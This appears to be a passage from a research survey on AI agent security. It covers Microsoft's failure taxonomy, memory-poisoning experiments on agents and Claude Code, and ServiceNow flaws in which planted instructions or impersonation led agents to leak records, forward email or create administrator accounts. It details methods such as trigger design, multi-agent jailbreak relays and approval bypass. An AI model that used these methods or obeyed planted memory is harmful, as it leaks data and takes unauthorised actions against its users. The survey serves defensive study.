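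Multi-agent jailbreaks get around filters that look for known jailbreak text. The attacker starts with a jailbreak that a filter would normally catch and works out how the agents change text as they pass it along. The attacker then writes a prompt that makes the second-to-last agent produce the complete jailbreak and send it directly to the last agent. A filter that checks only what users type would miss it. Bryan and colleagues write that Crescendo, a known technique that leads a model towards forbidden output in small steps, "is likely to work in this manner". That is a reasonable guess, but they don't report testing it.

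### Why memory poisoning counts as "existing"

The taxonomy does not class memory poisoning as novel, even though it depends on an agent acting on something it stored earlier. The failure had already appeared in AI systems that were not agents, which rules it out of the novel group. Rehberger's 2024 attacks on ChatGPT's memory needed only a chatbot that could save notes about its user.

Bryan and colleagues give two reasons why agents make memory poisoning worse. Most agent designs rely on memory, so there will be more memories to poison. Agents also act with less supervision, so a poisoned memory can do more damage. In their scenario, an attacker gets an agent to remember that whenever its user asks it to email something, it should also send everything to the attacker. A chatbot with the same false memory but no email tool couldn't send those emails.

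Cross-domain prompt injection is in the existing group for the same reason. The paper still calls it potentially the most significant failure for agents, because it is so common in systems that read outside data and can lead to other failures. "Existing" refers to a failure's history, not its severity.

In an interview quoted in *AI Agents Fail in Novel Ways, Put Businesses at Risk* (Lemos, 2025), the Microsoft paper's lead author, Pete Bryan, listed four of the more immediate challenges: agent compromise, indirect prompt injection, human-in-the-loop bypass and memory poisoning. Only agent compromise comes from the novel group. A company that read "novel" as "urgent" and started with that group would have put off the other three.

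### Why impersonation was supposed to do less harm

Impersonation was not on Bryan's list, and the paper states, without giving a reason, that its impact is "likely to be lower" than that of compromise. One plausible reason is that a compromised agent already has permissions, memory and connections to other systems, whereas an impostor starts with little more than a name and receives only the work that others send to that name.

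The harm an impostor can do depends on how the system grants authority. If "security_agent" has its own login to the billing system, an impostor without that login can read the refund requests it receives but cannot pay them. If the payment agent releases money at the request of anything called "security_agent", impersonating that agent could do as much harm as compromising it.

The paper's own list of effects doesn't help to settle the matter. It gives the same six possible effects for compromise and impersonation:

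- the agent pursues a purpose that its user or creator did not want;
- the attacker uses the agent's ability to act;
- users come to harm;
- users lose trust in the system;
- someone, or the system itself, makes a wrong decision;
- the agent stops being able to do its job.

The paper lists these same six effects for every novel security failure. Some versions of failure mode and effects analysis add numerical ratings so that engineers can rank the risks, but the paper does not. A security manager with money to fix only two of the six failures would get little help from the effects alone.

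### Overlapping categories

Several entries describe the same event. The paper lists agent compromise, another entry, as the main impact of a multi-agent jailbreak. Altering the flow of work between agents has its own category but is also listed as an impact of agent compromise. In the scenario for cross-domain prompt injection, an attacker adds a document containing an instruction to a retrieval database, which would fit equally well under targeted knowledge base poisoning.

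The categories overlap because they describe different kinds of things. Cross-domain prompt injection is a method of attack, incorrect permissions are a weakness that may exist in a system for years before anyone exploits it, and agent compromise is the result of an attack. If an attacker used an injection to compromise an agent with too many permissions, the incident would belong in all three categories. Microsoft acknowledged part of this problem in 2026, when it wrote that the original entry on compromise had not sufficiently separated the mechanism from the attacker's aim of redirecting the agent's goal.

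Other classifications have the same difficulty. *Clawed and Dangerous* (2026) sorts agent failures into nine classes and warns that they are not mutually exclusive. For instance, a compromised supply-chain component may enable an indirect prompt injection, which then leads to privilege escalation.

Overlapping categories do little harm in a checklist, since a tester who looks for the same weakness under two headings loses only a little time. They are a bigger problem for counting incidents, because two companies could suffer the same attack and record it under different names. The companies would need a rule, such as always recording the first failure, before they could add up their figures, and the taxonomy does not include one.

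### A list of failures without the paths between them

The taxonomy's larger gap in covering cascades is that it mostly treats failures one at a time. Each entry describes a failure and its possible effects, but the taxonomy doesn't explain in general how one failure makes another possible, or in what order they tend to happen.

Engineers have other methods for that. An event tree starts from one event and branches at each later step, depending on whether a safeguard works. A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards to the combinations of faults that could cause it.

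Suppose an attacker emails false bank details for a supplier to an agent that prepares payments. Money goes to the attacker if the agent stores the details (S), retrieves them for the next payment (R), and the person who approves payments misses the change (M). The probability of all three is

P(loss) = P(S) × P(R | S) × P(M | S and R)

where the vertical bar means "given that". With invented values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, each email has a 2% chance of success. If the attacker sends 50 emails and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

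The taxonomy has entries for memory poisoning and for getting past a human approver, but it can't be used to estimate how likely the second is once the first has happened, which may differ a lot from how likely it is on its own. An approver who would normally question new bank details may approve them if the agent writes in its summary that the supplier confirmed them, and a poisoned memory may cause the agent to write that.

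The idea of following such paths was already circulating. Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, reproduces an early list of agent risks that had an entry called "Agent Impact Chain and Blast Radius". The list's first version was planned for January 2025. *ATAG* (2025), published two months after Microsoft's taxonomy, assesses multi-agent applications using attack graphs, which show how an attacker can get from one step to the next.

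OWASP (2025) dates its own threat taxonomy to February 2025 and notes that Microsoft's paper refers to it. The December 2025 version explains that misplaced trust, dependencies between agents and cascading failures can turn threats to a single agent into system-wide ones. In one example, an attacker puts a false refund policy into memory shared by several customer-service agents, and other agents then apply it. OWASP's document is mainly a list, but it has a separate entry for the spread of false information, called "cascading hallucination attacks".

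Microsoft's paper does describe some connections between failures. It notes that prompt injection can lead to other failures, and warns that agents may expose data when their permissions combine in unintended ways. Its entry on loss of data provenance comes closest to describing a cascade. Agents pass a classified document among themselves, the label marking it as classified gets lost, and the final check, which relies on that label, lets a user see the contents.

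### What the authors meant it for

Some of these criticisms concern things that Microsoft did not intend the taxonomy to do. Microsoft recommended that engineers use it alongside their existing threat modelling when designing agents, and that security staff use it to guide their probing of a system before launch. It also suggested that testers use the taxonomy to generate "kill chains", the sequences of steps that an attacker would follow. Microsoft evidently knew that failures combine, and left it to people who know a particular system to work out how. Bryan gave Lemos much the same advice, saying that the failures most worth fixing depend on which agents a company uses.

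The paper leaves out failures that agents inherit from their underlying models, unless being part of an agent adds something new. It also warns that the list is incomplete and that not every entry will apply to every system. Microsoft called the taxonomy a "first iteration" and asked for contributions. The stated limitations don't mention the overlaps or the missing order of events, so a company could find a control for each of the 27 entries without checking whether a false note in a customer's case could lead to a payment. To check that, it would have to trace which of its agents read the note and what each of them has permission to change.

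## 2025 to 2026: experiments on poisoning an agent's memory

Microsoft's taxonomy paper listed memory poisoning as one of 27 failures and included an experiment that traced the consequences of a single poisoned email. Other teams then ran much larger experiments, and most found that an attacker can often get a false entry into an agent's memory. Their results differ widely on how often that entry later changes what the agent does, and the researchers disagree about how much access a realistic attacker would have.

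### Four stages from a planted note to a wrong action

A poisoned entry has to get through four stages before it does any harm:

1. The agent writes something from the attacker's text to memory (W).
2. The harmful part survives any filtering, summarising or rewriting (K, for "kept").
3. The memory system retrieves the entry during a later task (R).
4. The agent acts on it (A).

The chance that the entry causes harm in one later task is

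P(harm) = P(W) × P(K | W) × P(R | W and K) × P(A | W, K and R)

Suppose the four values are 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, so their product is 0.18. If the developer improves the search so that the agent always finds the relevant note, the third value rises to 1 and the product doubles to 0.36, even though the attacker has done nothing new.

The formula holds for any attack that has to pass all four stages, whatever the values are, so it predicts nothing by itself. It is useful for working out where an attack failed. Combining values from different studies would be a mistake, because each value depends on the model, memory system and wording tested. The formula also covers only one later task, while a note that stays in memory for a year may get hundreds of chances to influence a task.

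Researchers don't all divide the process at the same points. Many memory systems summarise a conversation before they save anything, which merges the first two stages. Definitions of "attack success rate" also differ. In one of the studies below, an attack counts as successful when the agent stores the false entry, and in another when the agent's answer follows that entry.

### Microsoft's email assistant

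Microsoft's red team tested an assistant that ran on GPT-4o and could respond to an email, ignore it or notify its user. The team first sent one poisoned email, which told the assistant to forward correspondence about the company's code and APIs (the interfaces programs use to communicate) to an outside address. The team then sent thirty test emails, ten for each action. The ten that needed a response were all about code and APIs, and the success rate is based on these ten.

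The attack succeeded in four of the ten cases. In the other six, it failed at the third stage because the assistant responded without checking its memory, where the note was already stored. Whenever the assistant did check, it followed the note.

The team then changed the assistant's standing instructions, telling it to search its memory before responding to any email and to save new information relevant to its user's work. The attack's success rate rose to over 80%. A developer might easily make the same change for ordinary reasons, because an assistant is less useful if it doesn't check its memory.

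The sample is so small that four successes in ten give a 95% confidence interval of about 12% to 74% for the true rate. All the test emails relied on the same planted instruction, so the experiment shows very little about how often an assistant would store such an instruction. It is better evidence of why the attack failed than of either percentage.

The team also noticed that the note's wording affected how visible the attack was. When the planted note was just an instruction to send emails to another address, the assistant often revealed the attack by mentioning this in its reply. With a revised note, the assistant answered the sender, then forwarded the thread separately. It still handled unrelated emails correctly, so a user who checked it on everyday mail would probably have noticed nothing wrong.

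### Poisoning a memory by asking questions

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) describes MINJA, an attack carried out by an ordinary user of an agent. It targets agents that save records of their past work and retrieve similar ones as examples. If several users share an agent's records, one of them can plant a bad record that the agent later uses as an example when working for the others.

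Suppose an attacker wants a support agent to answer questions about one customer with data from a different customer's account. MINJA does this in three parts:

- *Bridging steps* are a plausible chain of reasoning from the first customer to the second, perhaps that the company has moved the records.
- An *indication prompt*, which the attacker adds to an ordinary question, leads the agent to produce those steps itself. The agent then saves them as part of its own work.
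- *Progressive shortening* means repeating the question with less and less of the added prompt. In the end, the saved record contains a normal question followed by false reasoning.

When another user later asks about the first customer, the agent may retrieve this record and copy its reasoning. The attacker never accesses the database directly, and the victim only has to ask an ordinary question.

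The paper reports a high success rate across several agents and calls MINJA the first attack to poison this kind of memory through questions alone. It recommends keeping users' memories separate, which would remove the route the attack depends on. A company that did this would lose some of the benefit of having its agent learn from all its customers' cases.

### Objections to the early attacks

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) argue that earlier work gave the attacker too much access. In AgentPoison, a 2024 attack that used a trigger phrase, the attacker could add entries directly to the agent's memory store. The attacker in MINJA has to talk to the agent, which would normally require the user's login if the agent is a personal assistant.

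Torres and colleagues also criticise two later attacks. In *Zombie Agents* (2026), Yang, He and colleagues used malicious web pages to get search agents to save an attacker's instructions. Torres and colleagues say that this works only if the agent stores the same text hundreds of times, so simply removing duplicates would stop it. Srivastava and He's *MemoryGraft* (2025) poisons the past experience that an agent retrieves to guide new tasks. Torres and colleagues object that both teams tested their attacks only on agents they had built themselves, not on established ones.

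Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) say in *MemPoison* that earlier attacks, including MemoryGraft, assumed that a memory system stores whatever the user types. Modern systems usually pick out a few facts, rewrite them and discard the rest. Wang and colleagues accept that MINJA needs only ordinary conversation, but object that the attacker has to write a separate poisoned text for each question.

The objection about access is weaker for some company agents than for personal ones. Wang and colleagues give the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for Slack that keeps one memory for everybody in a channel. Any member could talk to it, and so could someone who had taken over a member's account. A customer-support agent talks to strangers by design, though it may keep a separate memory for each of them.

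### Attacks on a selective memory

To test their objection, Wang and colleagues built a personal, a medical and a financial agent and gave each 2,000 ordinary memories. They tried several attacks on a plain memory store, which keeps text as it arrives, and on three systems that select and rewrite it. The table gives the share of test questions for which the agent's answer followed the planted content, with ranges covering the three agents.

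| Attack | Plain store | A-Mem | LangMem | Mem0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison | 43–72% | 6–31% | 0–2% | 0–2% |
| MINJA | 6–45% | 11–26% | 1–3% | 3–14% |
| MemPoison | 92–99% | 89–90% | 77–83% | 91–95% |

AgentPoison did badly because its trigger was unrelated to the false content. The memory system often dropped the trigger as noise, saved it in a separate entry from the false content, or reworded it so that it no longer matched. MINJA worked less well when the system shortened or split the attack's reasoning.

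MemPoison is designed to prevent all three problems. The attacker puts the trigger and the false content into one statement in which each depends on the other, so the system is likely to save them together. An algorithm then searches for a trigger that looks like the name of a person, place or organisation, because models tend to keep names unchanged when they rewrite a text. Like AgentPoison's algorithm, it also favours triggers that make the embeddings of sentences containing them cluster together, away from those of ordinary sentences. Without the statement linking them, the trigger and the false content still reached Mem0's memory about half the time, but the attack never succeeded.

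The comparison is somewhat unfair to the older attacks. Wang and colleagues had to adapt AgentPoison to work through conversation, and they normally allowed only one poisoned entry, although they found that both older attacks needed more for similar retrieval. The low figures still support their main point that a high success rate on a plain memory store may disappear once a system selects what it remembers.

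MemPoison also requires its trigger to appear in the user's question or in something the agent reads, which the table leaves out. Every question used to measure its success contained the trigger, so the reported rates do not account for the chance that a real user would type it. The attacker might instead hide the trigger in a document that the user asks the agent to read. Either way, the four-stage product must also be multiplied by the probability that the trigger appears, which could be small in many companies.

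The team then tried the attack through the normal chat interface of Hermes, an open-source agent with long-term memory. They presented a malicious medical recommendation as the user's own preference, then started a new session and asked medical questions containing the trigger. The attack succeeded every time with Qwen3-max, DeepSeek-r1 and Kimi-k2.5, 71% of the time with GPT-5.4, and 12% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6.

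Claude's results depended on its role. In Hermes, Claude decided what to save, and the poisoned entry got into memory in 20% of attempts. In an earlier test, where a separate system managed the memory and Claude only answered questions, 92% of the poisoned entries got in and 88% of the attacks succeeded. Claude was evidently much better at refusing to save the false recommendation than at ignoring a false entry already in memory. Wang and colleagues attribute this to safety training, though the two tests also differed in subject and memory design.

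Their tests address the objection about selective memory but only partly address the one about access, because the attacker in the Hermes test was chatting as the user. Wang and colleagues describe how an attacker could instead plant the entry through a web page or shared document, but the Hermes test did not use that route.

### An email that states a false fact

Torres and colleagues limited their attacker to sending an email or a calendar invitation. In one scenario, the attacker sends an email saying that a colleague of the user has a new address. The assistant saves the address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker, without either the user or the assistant breaking any rule.

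The team called the attack GhostWriter and tested it on five published memory designs: A-Mem, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS. They ran each design with four models, including GPT-5.4-mini and an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama. The agents first processed five days of simulated office emails, meetings and calendar events. The team then ran 16 attack scenarios five times each, resetting the memory for every scenario.

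About 98% of the poisoned messages got into memory. With GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agents later retrieved them about 94% of the time. Averaged over all the models and memory designs, the attack changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time.

The figure was 98% largely because the agents automatically processed each incoming message into memory, so the attacker hardly needed to persuade them to save anything. Mem0 and ExpeL were exceptions because they transform a message before storing it and sometimes lost the harmful part. A company whose agent saves very little would probably see a much lower figure.

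The attackers did not know which embedding model the agents used. They used a different one to compare their messages with topics in a public collection of emails, and rewrote the messages until they were similar enough to the request they hoped the user would make. This makes GhostWriter more realistic than an attack designed for a known system. Some attackers in the study's threat model do know a good deal about the company, including colleagues' names and current projects, as a supplier or former contractor might.

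ExpeL, which stores examples of completed tasks instead of facts, resisted GhostWriter best. The attack changed its behaviour between 28% and 63% of the time, depending on the model. But ExpeL followed a standard prompt injection from another benchmark 92% of the time, while most of the other agents almost always ignored it. Choosing a memory design because it did well against one attack could therefore make another attack easier.

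The team tested blunt instructions as well as messages that stated false facts or made polite requests. The polite versions were less effective at getting agents to exceed their authority, for example by sending emails without the user's review, but they still led agents to leak information. False facts are a particular problem for companies because genuine messages also report new addresses, contacts and procedures, and an agent that ignored them all would soon be out of date.

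### Agents that save and check memory more often

Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, examined how the text gets written in the first place. They identified four "write channels":

- an explicit instruction to remember something;
- a standing policy in the agent's system prompt, such as to save anything important;
- compaction, when the system summarises a long session to save space;
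- the conversion of a completed task into a reusable procedure.

They also listed nine weaknesses that attackers can exploit through these channels. Two are in the model, which cannot reliably separate instructions from data or track where a statement came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague rules about what to save and don't require summaries to distinguish trusted sources from untrusted ones. The other five are in the surrounding software. For instance, an attacker can make a document long enough to trigger compaction while the malicious text is still in the context window. In an agent that refines its own procedures, a false step may become harder to remove as the agent builds later steps around it.

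Dash and colleagues then tested six classes of attack with MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases. In each case, they gave the agent a task involving poisoned outside content, inspected its memory afterwards, and started a new session with a related question. The targets were Hermes and OpenClaw, another open-source agent, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

In the table, "written" means that the false instruction or an equivalent reached memory. "Then followed" is the share of written entries that changed the agent's behaviour in the next session. The "both" columns show the product of the two rates.

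| What the attacker plants | OpenClaw: written | Then followed | Both | Hermes: written | Then followed | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A direct order to remember something | 18% | 44% | 8% | 43% | 86% | 37% |
| An order that waits for a common reply, such as "yes" | 68% | 14% | 9% | 76% | 93% | 70% |
| A claim repeated until a summary includes it | 45% | 11% | 5% | 85% | 70% | 59% |
| A false fact that looks worth saving | 8% | 6% | 0.5% | 65% | 42% | 27% |
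| A false record of a successful task | 32% | 12% | 4% | 73% | 35% | 26% |
| A false step in a reusable procedure | – | – | – | 58% | 62% | 36% |

OpenClaw has no channel for the last attack. The combined rate, averaged over the classes that apply, is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. Dash and colleagues report an average "attack success rate" of 50% for the two agents, but they use that term only for writing to memory. Reading it as the chance that an attack changes the agent's action would greatly overstate the danger for OpenClaw.

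Because both agents used the same model, the difference must come mostly from how they manage memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. OpenClaw retrieves memories only when it calls a search tool. This comparison fits Microsoft's result, in which the attack succeeded more often after the team told the assistant to check its notes. The comparison is much stronger evidence, because it comes from thousands of cases instead of ten emails.

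In one of the paper's examples, a web page causes the agent to record that its user prefers to skip two-factor authentication. In another, a document presents a false address for re-entering network credentials as standard company policy, without ordering the agent to remember anything. OpenClaw rarely saved false claims of this kind, but Hermes saved them more often than it saved direct orders.

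Dash and colleagues assumed an outsider who could neither log in as the user nor read the memory, so the objection about access does not apply to their tests. The tests were less realistic in how they delivered the poisoned text. For email, Slack and web pages, the benchmark placed the text next to the user's request and labelled it as untrusted outside data, instead of letting the agent fetch it with a tool. The label may have made the agent more careful, but the placement guaranteed that the agent saw the text. The follow-up question was always related to the planted entry, so the tests did not measure how long it would take for such a question to come up in everyday use.

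### What happens over many later tasks

*MemoryDojo* follows agents through 155 trajectories, each a series of tasks in separate sessions that share one memory, because a single follow-up question can't show how a false entry affects weeks of work. The tasks come from AgentDojo, an established benchmark for prompt injection, and cover office work, travel, banking and Slack. The researchers append one poisoned instruction to a single tool result, usually in the first session, with no further action by the attacker.

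They compared five memory systems, using GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model. These are the results for a simple attack when all the tasks in a trajectory came from the same area:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the instruction | Later tasks that retrieved it | Followed when retrieved | Later tasks affected | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 99% | 90% | 23% | 21% | 46% |
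| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 23% | 8% | 25% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 24% | 15% | 17% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 24% | 20% | 39% |

Multiplying the third and fourth columns gives the share of later tasks affected. The retrieval column already accounts for the storage rate, because it includes tasks from runs that stored nothing. Multiplying by the storage rate again would give 5% for Mem0 instead of 8%. This mistake is easy to make with the four-stage formula because published rates often have different denominators.

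Four of the systems stored the instruction almost every time, but their results differed after that. Graphiti, for example, keeps full records of past sessions but mostly returns short facts drawn from them. In one banking run, the full record contained the poisoned instruction word for word, but the retrieved facts omitted it. An investigator who searched that store would find the instruction, even though the agent did not receive it in that retrieval.

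The researchers then had another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, improve the attack using a description of each memory system and feedback from practice runs. The share of later tasks affected rose to 44% for A-Mem, 46% for Letta, 30% for Memora and 21% for Mem0, but only to 9% for Graphiti. Most of the increase for Letta came at the last stage. Letta retrieved the instruction only slightly more often, but the agent followed it 64% of the time, up from 24%.

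In the improved attack on A-Mem, the agent followed the instruction immediately in 19% of runs, but at some later point in 71% of them. A company that stopped testing after one session could therefore have missed most of the affected runs.

The false instruction also spread to new memory entries, because an agent that follows it may save an account of what it did that includes the instruction. In A-Mem, about 40% of the retrievals that returned poisoned text included one of these later entries, rising to 63% with the improved attack. Deleting the original entry would leave the copies in place, and an agent might treat several matching entries as confirmation that the false instruction was company practice.

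In the hardest test for the attacker, the researchers filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation before giving the agents mixed tasks from all four areas. Every system retrieved the poison less often than on similar mixed tasks without the long history. Letta's retrieval rate fell from 56% to 8%, and none of its tasks were affected. For Memora, only 5% of later tasks went wrong, but 45% of runs had at least one such failure. The share of runs matters more if the task is a payment, since one wrong transfer may be enough for the attacker.

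This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues, who found that MemPoison's entry still came first in over 95% of searches among 7,000 ordinary memories. The difference is probably that MemPoison's test questions contained a trigger phrase chosen to retrieve that one entry, whereas a poisoned instruction in *MemoryDojo* had to compete with everything else relevant to an ordinary request. An old, full memory therefore gives some protection against attacks without a trigger phrase, but much less against attacks that use one.

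*MemoryDojo* addresses both objections to the early work better than the other experiments do. The attacker controls a single tool result, only once, and each memory system processes it in its own way. But the banking tasks are simulated, and the study does not measure whether a real company's permission checks or human approvers would stop the resulting action.

### MemoryTrap and Claude Code

Cisco's researchers found a way to poison the memory of a product in use, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, and called it MemoryTrap. The attack starts when a user asks Claude Code to set up an untrusted code repository. The agent offers to install missing software packages, and the user agrees. One of the packages contains a script that runs during installation, which is a normal feature of the package manager and a well-known way to distribute malware.

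The script overwrites Claude Code's memory files for each of the user's projects. It also changes a global setting so that a command runs before every prompt and adds its output to what the model reads. Finally, it changes the user's command-line settings to turn automatic memory back on if the user has disabled it. The changes therefore affect other projects and persist after a restart.

In the version that Cisco tested, Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into its system prompt, where the model gave them high authority. The researchers planted a harmless instruction to begin every answer with a particular phrase, and Claude Code did so each time. They then planted bad security advice and asked where to store an API key, a password that one program uses to access another. Claude Code recommended a source file that would go into the shared code history, and gave no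 warning.

MemoryTrap avoids most of the uncertainty in the earlier experiments. The script writes the false memory itself, so the model does not decide whether to save it, and Claude Code loads the file automatically. Only the last stage depends on the model. But the attacker already has code running on the user's computer and could probably steal the API key directly. The main advantage of poisoning the memory is that the agent keeps giving bad advice after the installation has finished.

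In version 2.1.50 of Claude Code, Anthropic stopped putting user memories in the system prompt. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* calls this the right fix for the path that Cisco found, but a member of the Cisco team wrote the post, so it isn't an independent assessment. The change gives a poisoned memory less authority, but a malicious script can still change the user's files. Anthropic told Cisco that it treats the user of the computer as fully trusted, allows scripts running under that user's account to change settings and memories, and considers users responsible for checking the packages they install.

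In its introduction to an April 2026 interview, *Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users*, Help Net Security presents MemoryTrap as showing that one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (agents that another agent starts to do part of its work). Cisco's own account supports the claim about sessions, but it reports no test with a second user or a subagent, and mentions the spread of insecure practices to teammates only as a risk. In the interview, Idan Habler of Cisco explains in general terms that systems often share context between users and agents, so a poisoned memory could spread with it.

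That is plausible, and a poisoned agent might also pass on insecure code through a shared repository, but Cisco's experiment covered only the first agent's advice.

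## November 2025 to January 2026: false identity and misplaced trust between agents

A poisoned memory does harm because an agent relies on what it has stored. Agents and the software around them can also misidentify who is making a request. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the security company AppOmni published two such findings about ServiceNow, which sells software for running help desks and other internal services. In one, a user with few permissions wrote a support ticket that led an administrator's agents to copy out a record the user could not open. In the other, an outsider who knew an administrator's email address could get an agent to create a new administrator account.

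### Three failures with one name

Security researchers use "impersonation" for at least three different failures, and a company that fixes one can still be vulnerable to the others.

| What is false | Example | Missing check |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A program answers in place of the company's real fraud-checking agent | Is this program the agent it appears to be? |
| The user | A stranger asks for a password reset in an employee's name | Does this person control the employee's account? |
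| The authority | A genuine agent tells the billing agent that a manager has approved a refund | Did the manager approve it, and may this agent request it? |

Authentication checks for false agents and false users by establishing who is asking, while authorisation checks for false authority by establishing what the requester may do. Microsoft's 2025 taxonomy used "agent impersonation" only for false agents.

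**False agents** can enter a system that identifies agents by their place in the workflow. *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2026) points out that any program responding at the right place then counts as the legitimate agent. Attackers can exploit retries, because after an error the orchestrator calls the same place again without checking that the same program answers. The researchers found no such check in 45 recorded runs in which agents repeated failed calls. These runs show that the gap exists, but not that anyone has exploited it.

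An attacker may not need to copy a real agent. Under the A2A standard, an orchestrator reads each agent's card and picks the agent that seems best suited to the task. LevelBlue's *Agent in the Middle* describes a rogue agent whose card exaggerates its abilities so that the orchestrator will choose it. A cryptographic signature on the card would prove who issued it, but the issuer could still lie about what the agent does.

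An agent that detects an impersonator in one conversation may still trust him in the next. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which someone changed his Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. The agent checked the underlying user ID, which didn't match, and refused his requests. He then opened a new private channel, where the agent had no record of the earlier exchange. There it accepted the display name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access. The agent could have checked the ID again, but the software didn't require it to.

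A request can gain **false authority** from an added line that attributes it to someone important, such as an administrator, which the benchmark *TAMAS* (2025) calls "impersonation". An agent can also gain it by reporting high confidence. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that an agent may prefer a colleague reporting 95% confidence to one reporting 70%, and that an approval agent may treat such a score as independent validation, even though it is only the sender's assessment of its own work.

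### How a support ticket recruited a stronger agent

AppOmni's November finding concerned Now Assist, ServiceNow's set of AI agents. An agent that can't finish a task alone can get help from others, even if nobody has put them in the same workflow. A component called the Orchestrator searches for a suitable helper.

Aaron Costello, who did the research at AppOmni, identified three conditions for this, all of which ServiceNow's defaults met. The underlying model had to support the search, and both available models did. The agents had to belong to the same team, and ServiceNow automatically grouped agents that a company deployed to the same chat channel. Each agent had to be "discoverable", which was the default for any agent a company published. According to AppOmni, customers often did not realise that their agents were on a team.

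Costello tested this with two agents supplied by ServiceNow. One sorted incident tickets, and the other could read, create and update records. Only an administrator could use the channel where he deployed them. The attack went as follows:

1. A user who could create tickets, but not read other people's, filed one with an instruction hidden in its description.
2. The administrator asked the sorting agent to deal with the ticket.
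3. The sorting agent read the instruction, which called for copying text from another ticket. It lacked the tools to do this, so the system recruited the record-management agent.
4. The record-management agent read the other ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket.
5. The attacker opened his own ticket and read them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

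The attacker's own permissions would have blocked the copying, because ServiceNow's access rules barred him from the other ticket. The sorting agent had no tool for it. But Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the interaction, which in this case was the administrator. The access rules therefore worked as written and let the agent read a ticket that the administrator was allowed to read. They could not take into account that the instruction had come from the attacker.

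This is a confused deputy problem. It does not exactly match any entry in the table above, because no agent gave a false name or claimed a permission it lacked. The closest is false authority, since the record-management agent treated a low-level user's instruction as part of the administrator's task. The rule David C quoted, which lowers a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it reads, would have stopped the attack.

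### ServiceNow's answer

ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the settings more clearly. Costello told The Hacker News that the finding was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under the default settings.

ServiceNow's answer is partly right. Agents are more useful when they can find one another, and running an agent with its user's permissions is a common safeguard. The attack also worked only when the agents' tools ran autonomously, without asking the user to approve each step, and customers control that setting. A separate setting that forces supervised tools to run autonomously was off by default. When AppOmni later tested a record-management agent in a different attack, the agent's tool for creating records was in supervised mode. So although the defaults linked the agents, a company that kept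 its powerful tools supervised would have had a chance to catch the attack.

But "intended" applies to the individual features, not to their combined effect. No customer intends a junior employee to read a restricted ticket by asking an administrator's agent to fetch it. ServiceNow also knew better than its customers that ticket descriptions come from people with few permissions and that administrators' agents read them. Treating the problem as a matter of configuration also leaves the fix to customers. A vendor can install a security patch on the systems it hosts, but new documentation helps only the administrators who read it and change their settings.

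AppOmni has a commercial interest here, because its article advertises a product it sells to monitor ServiceNow agents for this kind of behaviour. The test does not show how many companies had set their tools to run autonomously, so it cannot show how widespread the risk was.

### BodySnatcher

The second finding was a security flaw in the ordinary sense, with a catalogue number, CVE-2025-12420. AppOmni called it BodySnatcher.

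ServiceNow's older chatbot, Virtual Agent, followed fixed conversation paths to do tasks such as filing a ticket. Companies could connect it to Slack or Microsoft Teams so that staff didn't have to log in to ServiceNow. Such a connection needs two checks. The outside service presents a secret to prove that it is a genuine integration, and ServiceNow then identifies the employee and links the conversation to that person's account.

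When ServiceNow added AI agents, it created new connections that let outside agents talk to its own. It protected these connections with a secret and an account link, both of which were weak. The secret was the same for every ServiceNow customer, so anyone who learned it could reach any company that had the connections active. The account link required only an email address, with no password or second factor. An outsider with the secret could therefore give an administrator's email address, and ServiceNow would treat the outsider's messages as the administrator's.

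Costello then found an internal conversation path for starting AI agents. It could start any active agent that the impersonated user had permission to run, even if the company had not deployed that agent to a channel. People had generally believed that an agent had to be deployed before anyone could use it. One agent that ServiceNow supplied to all customers could create records in any table, including the tables that list users and their roles. In the demonstration, Costello had it create a new user and make that user an administrator. He then reset the new account's password through the normal "forgot password" process and logged in.

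The agent asked for approval before each of the two changes. The attacker couldn't see these requests, because the agent's replies went to an address he did not control, but he could guess when they were due and send his approval anyway. The platform had already identified him as the administrator, so his approval counted. An approval step like this protects against an agent that has misunderstood its user, but it can protect against an impostor only if the request reaches the real user by some other route.

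AppOmni reported the flaw to ServiceNow on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed most of the systems it hosted by changing the secret and removing the powerful agent. It also emailed customers that day, according to AppOmni's timeline. The flaw was made public on 12 January 2026. The official record, published by MITRE (2026), rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10.

Nobody is known to have exploited the flaw. ServiceNow said it had no evidence of exploitation before the repair, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*, and an entry that the US cyber-security agency CISA added to the official record two days after disclosure lists exploitation as "none". But ServiceNow's conversation logs alone cannot rule out exploitation. Costello told TechInformed that they do not show whether the user who started a conversation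 was an impostor. Investigators would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar IP address in the transaction logs or a new account with an outside email address.

### An AI failure or a broken login?

In BodySnatcher, the agent received an order that appeared to come from an administrator. A real administrator was entitled to give that order, so even a model immune to prompt injection would have carried it out. Requiring a second factor before linking the account would have stopped the attack at that point, whatever agents the company had.

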